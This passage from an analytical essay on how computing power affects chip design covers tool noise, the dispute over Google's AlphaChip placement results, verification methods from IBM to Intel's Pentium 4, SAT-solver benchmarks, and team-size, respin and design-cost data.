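Today's tools also give results that are hard to predict. *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (Kahng, 2018) describes an experiment on a small processor in a 14-nanometre process. Near the highest speed the design could reach, changing the target frequency by just 10 megahertz could change the area of the finished layout by 6%. An engineer who sees a 3% improvement after changing the RTL therefore can't be sure the change caused it.

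Kahng blames the many shortcuts that programmers have added to handle bigger blocks in the same time. Designers also want more control over the results, so tool companies add more settings. A place-and-route tool now has well over ten thousand combinations of commands and options, and nobody can work out the best one in advance. Designers who must meet a schedule therefore "aim low" by asking for a slower or larger circuit than the tool might be able to produce.

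The alternative is to run the tool many times with different settings and keep the best result. Kahng suggested that software could manage tens to thousands of such runs at once, limited mainly by the available computers and software licences. In one experiment, a program made 40 rounds of five runs each and used earlier results to choose the next target frequencies, with no engineer involved.

This is an easy way to spend computing power, but the returns fall quickly. Kahng found that the noise roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose the area varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2%. If the runs are independent, the best of them will on average beat a typical run by this much:

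| Number of runs | Average gain from keeping the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |

The first nine extra runs gain 3.1%, while the 900 extra runs between 100 and 1,000 gain only 1.5%. The San Diego team's results fit this pattern. When they annealed one design ten times from different random starts, the value that annealing minimizes was about 1.5% lower for the best layout than for the average one. Cray and Kisch's designers presumably gained more from each comparison, because complete machines vary much more than repeated layouts of one design.

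Organising the runs better can help more than adding runs. Cheng and colleagues had earlier used 320 annealing runs that didn't communicate. Their new version runs 80 side by side and, at regular intervals, copies the eight best layouts over all the others, an idea that dates from 1994. With a quarter of the processors and no extra time, it reached a lower value of the cost function on two of three test designs, and the average value fell by 9%.

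Kahng also proposed saving computing time by stopping runs that are likely to fail. Detailed routers typically make 20 to 40 passes over a design to remove rule violations, which can take many days. Kahng's group used 1,400 log files from earlier runs to work out when a router was unlikely to succeed. Stopping a failing run after two days instead of six saves as much time as tripling the computer's speed.

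### AlphaChip

In 2020, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a way to place macros with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. *Nature* published the work in June 2021, and Google later named the method AlphaChip. Its main use was on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for running AI models, so an AI that laid out better TPUs would be close to a literal feedback loop.

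The method divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. The network then places the macros one at a time, each in the middle of a grid square. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters as if springs connected them, and calculates a penalty from wire length, density and congestion. The network's reward is the negative of this penalty, so over many attempts it learns to make choices that keep the penalty low.

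A weakness of this approach is that the network gets no useful reward until it has placed the last macro, which makes it hard to work out which choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts as a result. To address this weakness, Google pre-trained the network on other blocks (20 TPU blocks in the version it released) before training it on the block that engineers want to place.

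The Google team claimed that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than RePlAce and simulated annealing. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Goldie and Mirhoseini called the layouts "superhuman". According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the 2021 paper claimed savings of thousands of hours of human effort on each generation of TPU, and Google has used the method on its Axion processors too.

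If the thousands of hours saved were 5,000, that would be about two and a half person-years. Intel's 486 took at least 200 person-years by the rough count above, and a TPU surely takes more, so the saving would be around 1% of the effort or less. It could still shorten the schedule if other engineers were waiting for the layout.

### The case against AlphaChip

The first serious challenge came from inside Google, where a group of researchers wrote a paper in 2022 claiming that a properly written annealing program did better than the new method. Google declined to publish it. The San Diego team then spent months rebuilding the parts that Google hadn't released. In 2023, according to Communications of the ACM, the team concluded that human experts and simulated annealing beat Google's method in most of their tests.

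In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who later worked for Synopsys, combined these two evaluations and reached a much harsher verdict. He charged that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to check it. He also wrote that the method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and was slower. No reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open contest in 2023. Because Markov mostly compared the two existing evaluations, his paper isn't a third independent test.

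Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the team had left out pre-training, used far too little computing power, stopped training too early on some designs and tested on outdated manufacturing technologies. They also said the study hadn't been peer reviewed. If the method depends on pre-training, leaving it out is a serious flaw.

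So the San Diego team did the experiments again. They used the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024, about ten times as many processes to generate training attempts, twice the suggested length of training, and 7-nanometre designs. On the one test design that Google had made public, their network reached a slightly lower cost than Google's own posted result, which suggests that they were training it properly. Here are the results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, after complete routing:

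| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 | 4,429 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | under 12 hours of work |

AlphaChip used by far the most computing power and usually produced the longest wires. The computing comparison counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, as Google had done. Cadence's placer beat AlphaChip on wire length by 9 to 34% in all nine combinations of design and technology. Annealing beat it in seven, though AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six.

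AlphaChip's heavy use of computing wouldn't matter much if its layouts were better. At the cloud prices quoted by Cheng and colleagues, running AlphaChip on BlackParrot cost about $2,100, while running annealing cost about $36. A chip company would pay $2,100 for a layout with noticeably less wire.

Google's researchers were partly right that pre-training matters. Without it, AlphaChip's layout of BlackParrot had 47.8 metres of wire instead of 33.2. On an enlarged 7-nanometre design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed every time. The pre-trained network succeeded but took 189 hours, whereas annealing found a layout with 12% less wire in 10 hours. On three small designs, pre-training didn't noticeably shorten training, although Google researchers had reported that starting from scratch took five times as long.

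More computing might not help, because the cost AlphaChip minimizes is a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. The San Diego team took 30 of its layouts of one design, all with fairly low costs, and finished routing them. When any two were compared, the one with the lower cost had less wire about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Searching harder will lower the cost but may not make the chip faster. Annealing has the same problem when it uses this cost.

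Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng aren't neutral, since they helped write RePlAce, one of the rival methods. But most of the best wire lengths came from Cadence's tool rather than theirs. They have also published their scripts and data, and others have reproduced their annealing results. Kahng reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication and wrote a commentary to go with it, but he later changed his assessment and retracted the commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

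### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Nature* investigated the paper's claims and let it stand, with an addendum in September 2024 that gave more detail about the method. This didn't settle whether AlphaChip is better than other placers. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by outsiders that had reproduced the original claims. Goldie and colleagues accused Markov, one of the critics, of not disclosing that he had co-written one of the papers he was assessing. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published a later version of his critique, has attached an expression of concern while it investigates.

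Google's strongest remaining argument is that its engineers use AlphaChip on real chips, including blocks with more than 500 macros. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what the same engineers would get from a commercial placer. AlphaChip could still save the engineers time if it fits well into their workflow. Google may also have an internal version that performs better on TPU blocks than the public one does on BlackParrot.

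Researchers are still working on the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, from April 2026, proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of relying on a crude measure of layout quality. Its title suggests that the field hasn't reached expert level yet. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded Ricursive, a company that uses AI to design chips.

Google could resolve much of this by publishing AlphaChip's results on public designs. Patrick Madden, a placement researcher, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, Google could run the benchmarks itself and "we would all be astonished at how good it is". Comparing AlphaChip with a current commercial placer on TPU blocks, with the same amount of engineers' time for each, would be even more useful.

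## Verification: where most of the computing power goes

Verification can use far more computing power than placement, because engineers can always run another test. Gelsinger and colleagues wrote in 2010 that simulating the RTL took more than 80% of Intel's design computing. Three years later, Krishnapura told EnterpriseTech that logic design, which includes this simulation, used 70% of the computing on a chip project, and physical design used the other 30%. The figures don't quite agree, but by either one, faster computers have more work to speed up here than anywhere else in the design process.

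### Why checking outgrows the chip

A multiplier for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 146 years for them to become fast enough to finish in one year. This multiplier has no memory, but a chip with memory also has stored states to test, and doubling its storage squares the number of possible states.

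Engineers test only a sample, but the sample has to grow too. A larger chip has more gates to evaluate in each simulated clock cycle, and it needs more cycles because it has more features that can interfere with each other. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. As an illustration, if a chip doubles in size and needs twice as many cycles, the work quadruples. Gelsinger and colleagues say only that checking a full processor has grown "non-linearly" with its size.

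The computing time for each simulated cycle is easier to measure. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) gives simulation speeds for two designs on the same workstation. A PowerPC processor with a million transistors ran at 350 cycles a second, and a system of eight Power3 processors, with 128 million transistors, ran at 10. The larger design had 128 times as many transistors but ran only 35 times slower, partly because the simulator could evaluate identical processors together.

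### Simulation in software

A traditional simulator records when each signal changes and works out what else changes as a result. For the 3081 mainframe, IBM checked the timing separately, so its simulator could ignore delays and evaluate the gates in a fixed order once per clock cycle. This made simulation 10 to 100 times as fast. The speedup came from a better method and a stricter style of design, so an old computer would have benefited too.

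The 3081 was the first IBM product to rely on simulation to check its logic. Simulation found 84% of the logic errors before IBM built the hardware. By 2000, IBM's standard was above 96%, so the share of errors that escaped had fallen from 16% to less than 4%. IBM ran the 3081's design software on System/370 computers, a clear case of using computers to check their successor.

Simulation was still slow two decades later, when Intel was designing the Pentium 4. The chip, launched in November 2000, had 42 million transistors, and its design ran to more than a million lines of RTL. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* that the full model ran at about half a cycle a second on the team's oldest IBM workstations, 3 to 5 cycles a second on Pentium III computers, and about 15 on the Pentium 4 computers Intel later began adding.

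Intel's new processor ran the simulation of its own design three to five times as fast as the previous processor did, which is unusually direct evidence for the feedback loop. The comparison is rough because Bentley doesn't give the computers' clock speeds or say whether the model had changed.

By tape-out, several thousand computers had simulated 238 billion clock cycles. The finished chip, at 1.5 gigahertz, gets through that many in under three minutes. (Bentley compares the total to two minutes on a 1-gigahertz processor, but it comes to four.)

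Slow simulation also influenced which tests people wrote. A suite of more than 12,000 tests covered less than 10% of the paths through the chip's microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out its more complicated operations. The test writers had avoided page faults and similar events because these took so long to simulate. When the team changed the tests to include them, it found several more bugs. Faster computers might have made this shortcut unnecessary, but Intel discovered the gap by measuring what its tests covered.

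More computing might not have brought the tape-out forward. Bentley says the team kept verification off the critical path, so other work set the date. The RTL was largely complete 18 months before tape-out, apart from fixes for bugs and slow signal paths, but Bentley doesn't say how much of that time anyone spent waiting for simulations. The benefit may have come after tape-out. Intel approved the chip for production ten months later, a company record for a new design of this kind, which Bentley attributes to the quality of the first chips.

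Of the 7,855 logic bugs the team recorded before tape-out, engineers found 1,554 by reading the code, without simulation. They found 5,809 by running tests, most of them by testing six parts of the chip separately. Testing the parts separately let the engineers start before the full model worked and trigger rare situations that were hard to reach from outside.

### Computers built to check computers

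As chips approached a million transistors in the 1980s, Dally warned in *The MOSSIM Simulation Engine Architecture and Design* that verification was outgrowing general-purpose computers. IBM was already building special-purpose ones. In *The IBM Yorktown simulation engine*, Pfister (1986) described a machine that could simulate up to two million gates at over three billion gate evaluations a second, and estimated that it could run a model of IBM's 3081 mainframe at 1,000 instructions a second. IBM had used software to check the real 3081.

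Its successor did check real products. *The IBM engineering verification engine* (Beece, Deiberg and colleagues, 1988) describes this machine, which was based on the Yorktown design. It contained a network of simple processors, each holding a list of up to 8,192 logic operations. The machine simulated one clock cycle each time all the processors completed their lists. According to Darringer and colleagues, it ran a model of a multiprocessor computer, including memory and input/output boards, at 250 to 1,000 cycles a second, compared with 0.5 cycles a second for software on a System/370 mainframe. At the peak, IBM's product teams shared nine of these machines.

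The engine ran much slower whenever it had to wait for the ordinary computer that supplied the tests and checked the results. So IBM's engineers translated some of the test programs into logic and ran them inside the engine too.

A Fujitsu project gives a rare hint of how much time such machines could save. Fujitsu had simulated its M780 mainframe on that machine's predecessor, the M380. It then built a simulation machine with up to 64 special processors, which it said was 3,000 times as fast as the M380 at this work. Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu hoped to halve the time for testing a new design, to six months. By the waiting-time formula, a 3,000-fold speedup would halve the schedule only if computers had been holding up the testing for about half of it, with the other six months spent on work the new machine couldn't speed up.

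Emulation goes further than these simulation machines by configuring hardware to behave like the new chip. Before the Pentium's tape-out, Intel divided its logic among 14 Quickturn machines, with three for the floating-point unit, four for the caches and seven for the rest, and put the memories on separate boards. Intel's *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium* gives the emulator's speed as 300,000 cycles a second, compared with tens of cycles a second for simulation.

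At that speed the engineers could run real software. An operating system that takes a minute to start on the finished 60-megahertz chip would take a little over three hours on the emulator and nearly four years in a simulation running at 30 cycles a second. The team started all the major operating systems, ran dozens of applications and found several faults. Intel said this saved a few months in ramping up production. The emulator ran roughly 10,000 times as fast as the simulation, but the time saved was a small part of a project that lasted several years.

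Emulators also have limits. *The Great Divide* (Rizzatti, 2026) reports that setting up a design on early emulators took weeks or months, and that engineers had to choose in advance which internal signals to see. IBM's later machines used arrays of processors to avoid these problems. Quickturn turned one of them into a commercial product, and Cadence's current Palladium emulators descend from it. The emulator company EVE (2009), which is unrelated to IBM's engine of the same name, advertised 5 million cycles a second for a design with 100 million gates and 1 million for one with a billion.

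The table shows how much slower each method was than a real chip, if we take "tens" of cycles as 30 and assume that the billion-gate chip would run at 2 gigahertz.

| Chip | Method | Cycles per second | Time to run one second of the chip's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | Software simulation | about 30 | 23 days |
| Pentium | Emulation | 300,000 | 3.3 minutes |
| Pentium 4 | Software on Pentium III computers | 3 to 5 | 10 to 16 years |
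| Pentium 4 | Software on Pentium 4 computers | about 15 | 3 years |
| Billion-gate chip | Emulation, 2009 | 1 million | 33 minutes |

Software simulation fell further behind the chips it modelled between the Pentium and the Pentium 4. Intel had much faster computers by the end of the 1990s, but its simulations of the Pentium 4 completed fewer cycles a second than its earlier simulations of the Pentium, and the Pentium 4 itself ran 25 times as fast as the Pentium.

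### Equivalence checking

Some checks need no test inputs at all. Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the gates, always give the same result. IBM's program for this, used on the 3081, split the problem on one signal at a time. Take the expression that logic synthesis factored earlier:

*ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)

If *a* is 1, both sides reduce to *c* + *d*. If *a* is 0, the left side becomes *bc* + *bd* and the right side becomes *b*(*c* + *d*). Setting *b* to 1 then gives *c* + *d* on both sides, and setting it to 0 gives 0 on both. These three cases cover all 16 combinations of inputs. Large circuits can still produce an enormous number of cases, but the program can compare the logic between one set of registers and the next instead of following the chip through every possible state.

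On the 3081, this removed the need to simulate the gates to check their behavior. Engineers instead simulated the simpler RTL and proved that the gates matched it.

Intel made a similar change on the Pentium. Its engineers still drew the datapath by hand, and they had checked the drawings against the RTL by simulation, which used a great deal of computing and missed some errors. Gadi Singer, who managed the project's design automation, combined two existing programs. One turned the drawings back into logical expressions, and the other, from Intel's logic synthesis system, compared those expressions with the RTL.

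Gelsinger and colleagues say that engineers no longer had to write any tests to compare two descriptions of a design, and that the comparison ran in a fraction of the time it had taken before. Intel got this gain from better software, much of which came from its work on synthesis. But equivalence checking can't find a mistake that is in both descriptions.

### The division bug

The Pentium went on sale in 1993 with a mistake in its division circuit. The 486 had worked out one bit of the answer at a time, but the Pentium worked out two by looking up the next digit in a table with 2,048 entries. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a later negative digit could correct one that was slightly too large. But five entries that should have held 2 held 0, and the method can't recover from an error that large.

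*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope analysis of the chip, explains that only about one in 9 billion random divisions gave a wrong answer because of these entries. The error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel found the bug itself in May 1994 and quietly corrected later chips. That October, Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that the Pentium got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

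In principle, more computing could have found the bug. A 64-bit division needs at least 32 steps at two bits each. If each step takes one clock cycle, the emulator could have tried 9 billion random divisions in about 11 days, while software running at 30 cycles a second would have needed about 300 years. The emulator ran trillions of cycles before tape-out, but on tasks such as starting operating systems, which test division poorly.

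Whether emulation could have caught the bug also depends on how it got into the chip. Intel said that a script had left out a few entries when copying the table into the circuit. If so, the RTL may have been correct, and so may the emulator that the engineers configured from it. *Intel's $475 million error* argues instead that someone used the wrong boundary line when calculating the table. Its evidence is that the missing entries are exactly the ones this mistake would leave out. If that is right, the RTL was probably wrong too, and an equivalence check would have passed.

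In either case, a program that compared the 2,048 entries in the finished circuit with the correct mathematical limits would have found the bug. It would have finished almost instantly, even on a computer from the 1970s. Intel had enough computing power, but nobody ran such a check.

Intel then put much more effort into formal proof. On the Pentium 4, engineers wrote separate specifications for the floating-point units and the circuits that decode instructions, then used software to try to prove that the RTL met them. By tape-out, the team was maintaining over 10,000 proofs. This work found more than 100 bugs, and Bentley thought that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture.

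One bug was in multiplication, which has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries, so at a billion tests a second, engineers would have waited about 16,000 years on average to see it. Proving the whole chip correct was still far beyond the tools of the time, and Intel continued to rely mainly on simulation.

### Old solvers on new computers

Many formal checks today use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which looks for values that make a set of logical conditions all true. To compare two circuits, engineers use the solver to search for an input that makes the circuits' outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

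Suppose a solver must satisfy the conditions "*a* or *b*", "not *a* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *c*". It might guess that *a* is true. The last two conditions then require *c* to be both true and false, so the guess was wrong. Older solvers backed up and tried the next possibility. Since the late 1990s, solvers have also identified why a guess failed and recorded the reason as a new condition, here "not *a*". On a large problem, one such condition can rule out a vast number of later guesses.

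In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested how much of the progress in SAT solvers came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers. They ran old and new solvers on a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
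|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 80 problems on the new computer, and the new solvers solved an average of 94 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the lead is small, and the two combinations tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve.

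The gains from the new computer and the new solvers also depended on each other. On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old computer. Changing only the computer added 27, and changing only the solvers added 41. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Synthesis at Intel followed the same pattern.

Some programs hardly benefited from two decades of hardware improvements. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a solver that didn't learn from failed guesses, and it solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. When Knuth's preprocessor simplified the problems first, the same solver solved 45 on the new computer instead of four.

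The test understated the gains from hardware in some ways, because it ignored the new computer's ability to run several processes at once and let each solver use only a tiny part of the computer's memory. It also understated the gains from the new solvers, whose developers had tuned them for modern processors. This may be why MapleSat did so badly on the old computer. The problems came from general competitions, so the balance between hardware and solver gains could be different for chip verification.

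### How fast design computing has grown

Intel's design computing grew about 34% a year from 2009 to 2019, measured by performance on its own design software, according to its slides in *Efficiency through IT Hardware, Software & Process*. That is a 19-fold increase, while transistor counts that double every two years grow 32-fold in a decade. If verification work grew as the square of the number of transistors, it would have grown about 1,000-fold. Intel must therefore have simulated more efficiently, reused more logic that it had already checked, or checked a smaller share of what could go wrong.

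Early in this period, all of the growth came from better machines. The number of design servers fell from 56,000 in 2009 to 39,000 in 2012, while their total capacity rose. More recently, Intel has also added machines. Its slides show 227,000 servers across the company in 2017, and Intel (2025) reported 430,000 in 2024. The feedback loop can account for what each new server adds over an old one, but not for Intel's decision to buy more of them.

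The speed of a single simulation grew much less than the total work a processor could do. By Intel's measure, an eight-core processor from 2012 did 25 times as much design work as a single-core one from 2004, but most of that gain came from the additional cores. Each core was only about three times as fast, a gain of 15% a year. At that pace, NVIDIA's best-case result for Vera represents about three years of progress.

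For many tests, faster cores may not have shortened the wait. Krishnapura said that Intel's designers often sent their work to the big clusters overnight and looked at the failures in the morning. A faster computer then helps only when it cuts a two-night run to one night or lets the engineers run more tests in the same night.

NVIDIA now uses billions of hours of computing a year to verify its designs, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026). If these are single-core hours, each billion would keep about 114,000 cores busy all year. Verification takes this much computing partly because customers now judge a chip by how well it runs their software, so engineers want to run that software before tape-out. Synopsys' *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification* refers to trillions of cycles. A trillion cycles would take about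 2,100 years at the speed of the Pentium 4 simulations, 12 days on an emulator running at a million cycles a second, and less than six minutes on a finished chip at 3 gigahertz.

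## Team sizes, schedules and design costs

Chip designers now have far more computing power than they had in the 1980s. If this sped up computer design, projects should have become shorter. Few companies publish the figures needed to check this. According to Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011), a competitor could use them to estimate a company's costs and how far that company could lower its prices.

Intel's engineers have published more than most, and the company's projects became much bigger without becoming much shorter. The 386 and the 486 each took about four years, though the team grew from a planned average of 12 or 13 people to 100 or more. The Pentium 4, which had about 150 times as many transistors as the 386, took at least 28 months, counting only the time from largely complete RTL to approval for production.

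Competition may explain why the schedules barely changed. Clock speeds were rising across the industry, and in 2001 the ITRS suggested that a week of design time was equivalent to roughly 1% of a chip's speed. A chip released six months late would have to be about 30% faster to be as competitive.

That sounds like a reason to use better tools to finish early, but it needn't be. Suppose a team does *w* units of useful work a week for *t* weeks, and the speed of the finished chip is

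speed = (*wt*)^*a*

Another week then raises the speed by a fraction of about *a*/*t*, however large *w* is. The team should stop when this falls to 1%, which happens after 100*a* weeks, or 100 weeks if *a* is 1. If better tools double *w*, the chip is twice as fast, but the best time to stop is still 100 weeks. Real projects aren't this simple, but the example shows how a company could gain a lot from better tools without shortening its projects.

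### Engineers per project

The longest series of staffing figures comes from the Wilson Research Group, which surveys the industry every two years for Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, gives results from 1,492 participants. A little over half worked on chips of the kind described so far, and the rest on FPGAs, which users can reconfigure after manufacture. Foster's slides give the average number of engineers on a chip project at its busiest point:

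| | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineers | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Verification engineers | 4.8 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Total | 12.6 | 21.1 | 21.7 |

The average project's total grew about 4% a year, far less than the 30% a year that the SEMATECH gap implied would be needed for staff on leading-edge chips. At 30% a year, a team would have become 30 times as large over the same 13 years. But the average is weak evidence about the largest processors, because a third of the chips in the 2020 survey had fewer than a million gates.

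Nearly three quarters of the extra engineers worked on verification. Foster says that simulation had improved partly because processor clock speeds were rising, and that it couldn't keep up with growing chips once clock speeds levelled off. The sharp rise in verification staff up to 2014 fits this explanation. But engineers also had more to check, such as security features and the interaction between hardware and software, so slower progress in processors is unlikely to be the only cause.

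Processor teams had even more verification engineers per design engineer. The ITRS wrote in 2001 that microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. By 2020, Foster found that five to one was "not unusual". Design engineers also spent 47% of their time on verification in 2020. If verification engineers did only verification, it took up about three quarters of all engineering time on an average project.

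Verification engineers spend more time thinking than running simulations. They spent 41% of their time debugging, 19% building test environments, 13% planning, and 24% writing tests and running simulations. Even if that 24% were all spent waiting for computers, infinitely fast ones would free less than a quarter of an engineer's time, plus some debugging time, since engineers often rerun a test to find out why it failed. This is the best available hint about *f*, the fraction of a project for which computers hold people up. It suggests that *f* is modest, though a few engineers waiting for one crucial run can delay everybody.

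Bigger chips need surprisingly few extra engineers. In 2020, projects with fewer than a million gates had about 10 engineers at their busiest, those with 1 to 80 million had 17, and those with more than 80 million had 34. The largest chips had at least 80 times as many gates as the smallest, but only about three and a half times the staff. These teams all worked at the same time and could buy the same computers and software, so progress in computers can't explain why the largest chips needed so few extra engineers. Reuse and copying probably explain much of it, since chips in the largest group contained 4.3 processors on average, compared with one in the smallest group. Large projects may also last longer, which a peak headcount doesn't capture.

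### Late projects and chips that need another try

If engineers find a serious fault in the finished chip, they correct the design and have the factory make it again. This is called a respin. The share of chips that go into production without one has fallen steeply since 2020:

| Survey | Chips that worked first time | Projects that finished late |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
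| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The 2022 figures come from Siemens EDA, and the 2024 figures from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The 5% comes from Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Verification took 56% of project time in 2020 and, according to the same study, roughly half in 2026, so the share hardly changed while the results got much worse.

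The fall from 24% to 14% spans a change in how the survey found participants, so part of it may reflect who answered rather than a real decline. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that until 2022 the survey used industry lists, including members of the company's own training site, and that from 2024 it used a firm that supplies qualified respondents. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still described the older method, which is a reason for caution.

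The drop from 14% to 5% is too large to be explained by random sampling error, which is only two or three percentage points on the 5% figure, given the 320 chip engineers in the 2026 survey. The mix of chips is a more serious problem, because an especially large number of participants in 2026 worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens EDA warns against any single explanation and points out that firmware, power and security problems now cause respins alongside ordinary logic errors.

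Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that expects a respin can send its first version to the factory sooner and find the remaining bugs on real silicon, which runs tests much faster than any simulator. The fall in first-time success could therefore partly reflect a deliberate choice to save time.

The figures for late projects compare the finish with the original plan. If managers set a more ambitious date each year, projects could get shorter and still finish later than planned, so the surveys don't show whether projects take longer than they used to. They are evidence against the idea that tools have made schedules comfortable. Foster, who argued in 2013 that the industry never felt the productivity gap, now speaks of a "Productivity Gap 2.0".

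AI hasn't reversed this so far. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 83% of all 604 participants, including those working on FPGAs, said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9% had integrated it broadly. Participants most often named better productivity and faster debugging as benefits. Results could have been worse without AI.

### What happens when companies add people

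Many companies add engineers when a project is running late. The consulting firm McKinsey studied more than 2,000 chip projects, and its *Improving semiconductor R&D* reports that companies often badly underestimated how many people a project would need and had to catch up later. Poor planning can therefore make a project late even when the tools work well.

McKinsey's *Getting the most from R&D teams*, which draws on more than 2,000 projects at more than 75 companies, found that productivity fell as teams grew and as companies spread the work over more sites. If doubling a team made each engineer 20% less productive, the team's output would rise by 60% instead of 100%, and a 24-month project would take 15 months instead of 12.

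This complicates measuring the feedback loop. Suppose new tools would double an engineer's output in a team of fixed size, but the company also quadruples the team to design a much larger chip. If output per engineer falls by 20% each time the team doubles, quadrupling it reduces that output to 64% of what it would have been, so measured productivity rises by only 28%. Slow growth in transistors per engineer-month could therefore hide a bigger improvement in the tools.

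McKinsey's finding may partly reflect the difficulty of the chips, with harder ones getting larger teams and lower output per person. Its database is meant to measure different projects consistently, which should reduce this problem, but like the Numetrics unit it is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well it does this. McKinsey also sells staffing advice to the same companies.

Companies may be unable to hire more engineers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) projected that the United States would be short of 23,000 chip designers by 2030. The association was arguing for public help with training, so it had an interest in showing a shortage, but a real one would make each hour that software saves worth more.

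### The roadmap's cost model

The most spectacular estimates of what design tools achieved are in dollars. The ITRS used a model that, as Kahng explains, starts from design productivity and adds what engineers, computers and software licences cost. In simplified form:

design cost = (transistors ÷ transistors per engineer-month) × cost per engineer-month

Suppose a chip has 10 million transistors to design. If an engineer completes 10,000 a month and costs $15,000 a month, including equipment, the chip takes 1,000 engineer-months and costs $15 million. If the engineer completes only 440 a month, the cost is about $341 million.

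These invented numbers come close to the ITRS's result for 2001. Its example was a low-power chip for a handheld organizer, which cost about $15 million to design. According to the model, the chip would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design technology since 1993. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* describes a talk twelve years later in which Kahng updated the comparison. A consumer chip of 2011 cost about $40 million to design, and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances made between 1993 and 2009.

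The second comparison gives a 190-fold saving, but that figure depends heavily on the year in which the tools are assumed to have stopped improving. According to Kahng, the 2013 edition of the model put the cost of a similar chip that year at $45.4 million, or $1 billion with the technology of 2000. Assuming that the tools stopped improving seven years later therefore reduces the saving to 22-fold. In the same model, the cost rises from $45.4 million to $3.4 billion by 2028 if nothing improves after 2013. That is an increase of 33% a year, so productivity would have to rise by about a third every year to hold the cost steady.

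The 2001 figures also fit badly with the same industry's productivity figures. Cutting the design cost from $342 million to $15 million in eight years requires productivity to grow by 48% a year, but the 1997 roadmap gave 21% for processor designers. At 21%, the organizer chip would have cost about $75 million. An organizer chip can use far more ready-made blocks than a new processor, which may explain some of the difference.

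The model is weak evidence for the feedback loop in any case, because its productivity gains come from software, reuse and people, while computers appear as a cost. None of the advances named on the 2001 chart is a faster computer. They include in-house place and route, better implementation tools, the reuse of small and then large blocks, and "tall thin" engineers, who can handle several stages of a design. Some of these advances would, however, have been impractical on the computers of 1993.

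### Objections to the model

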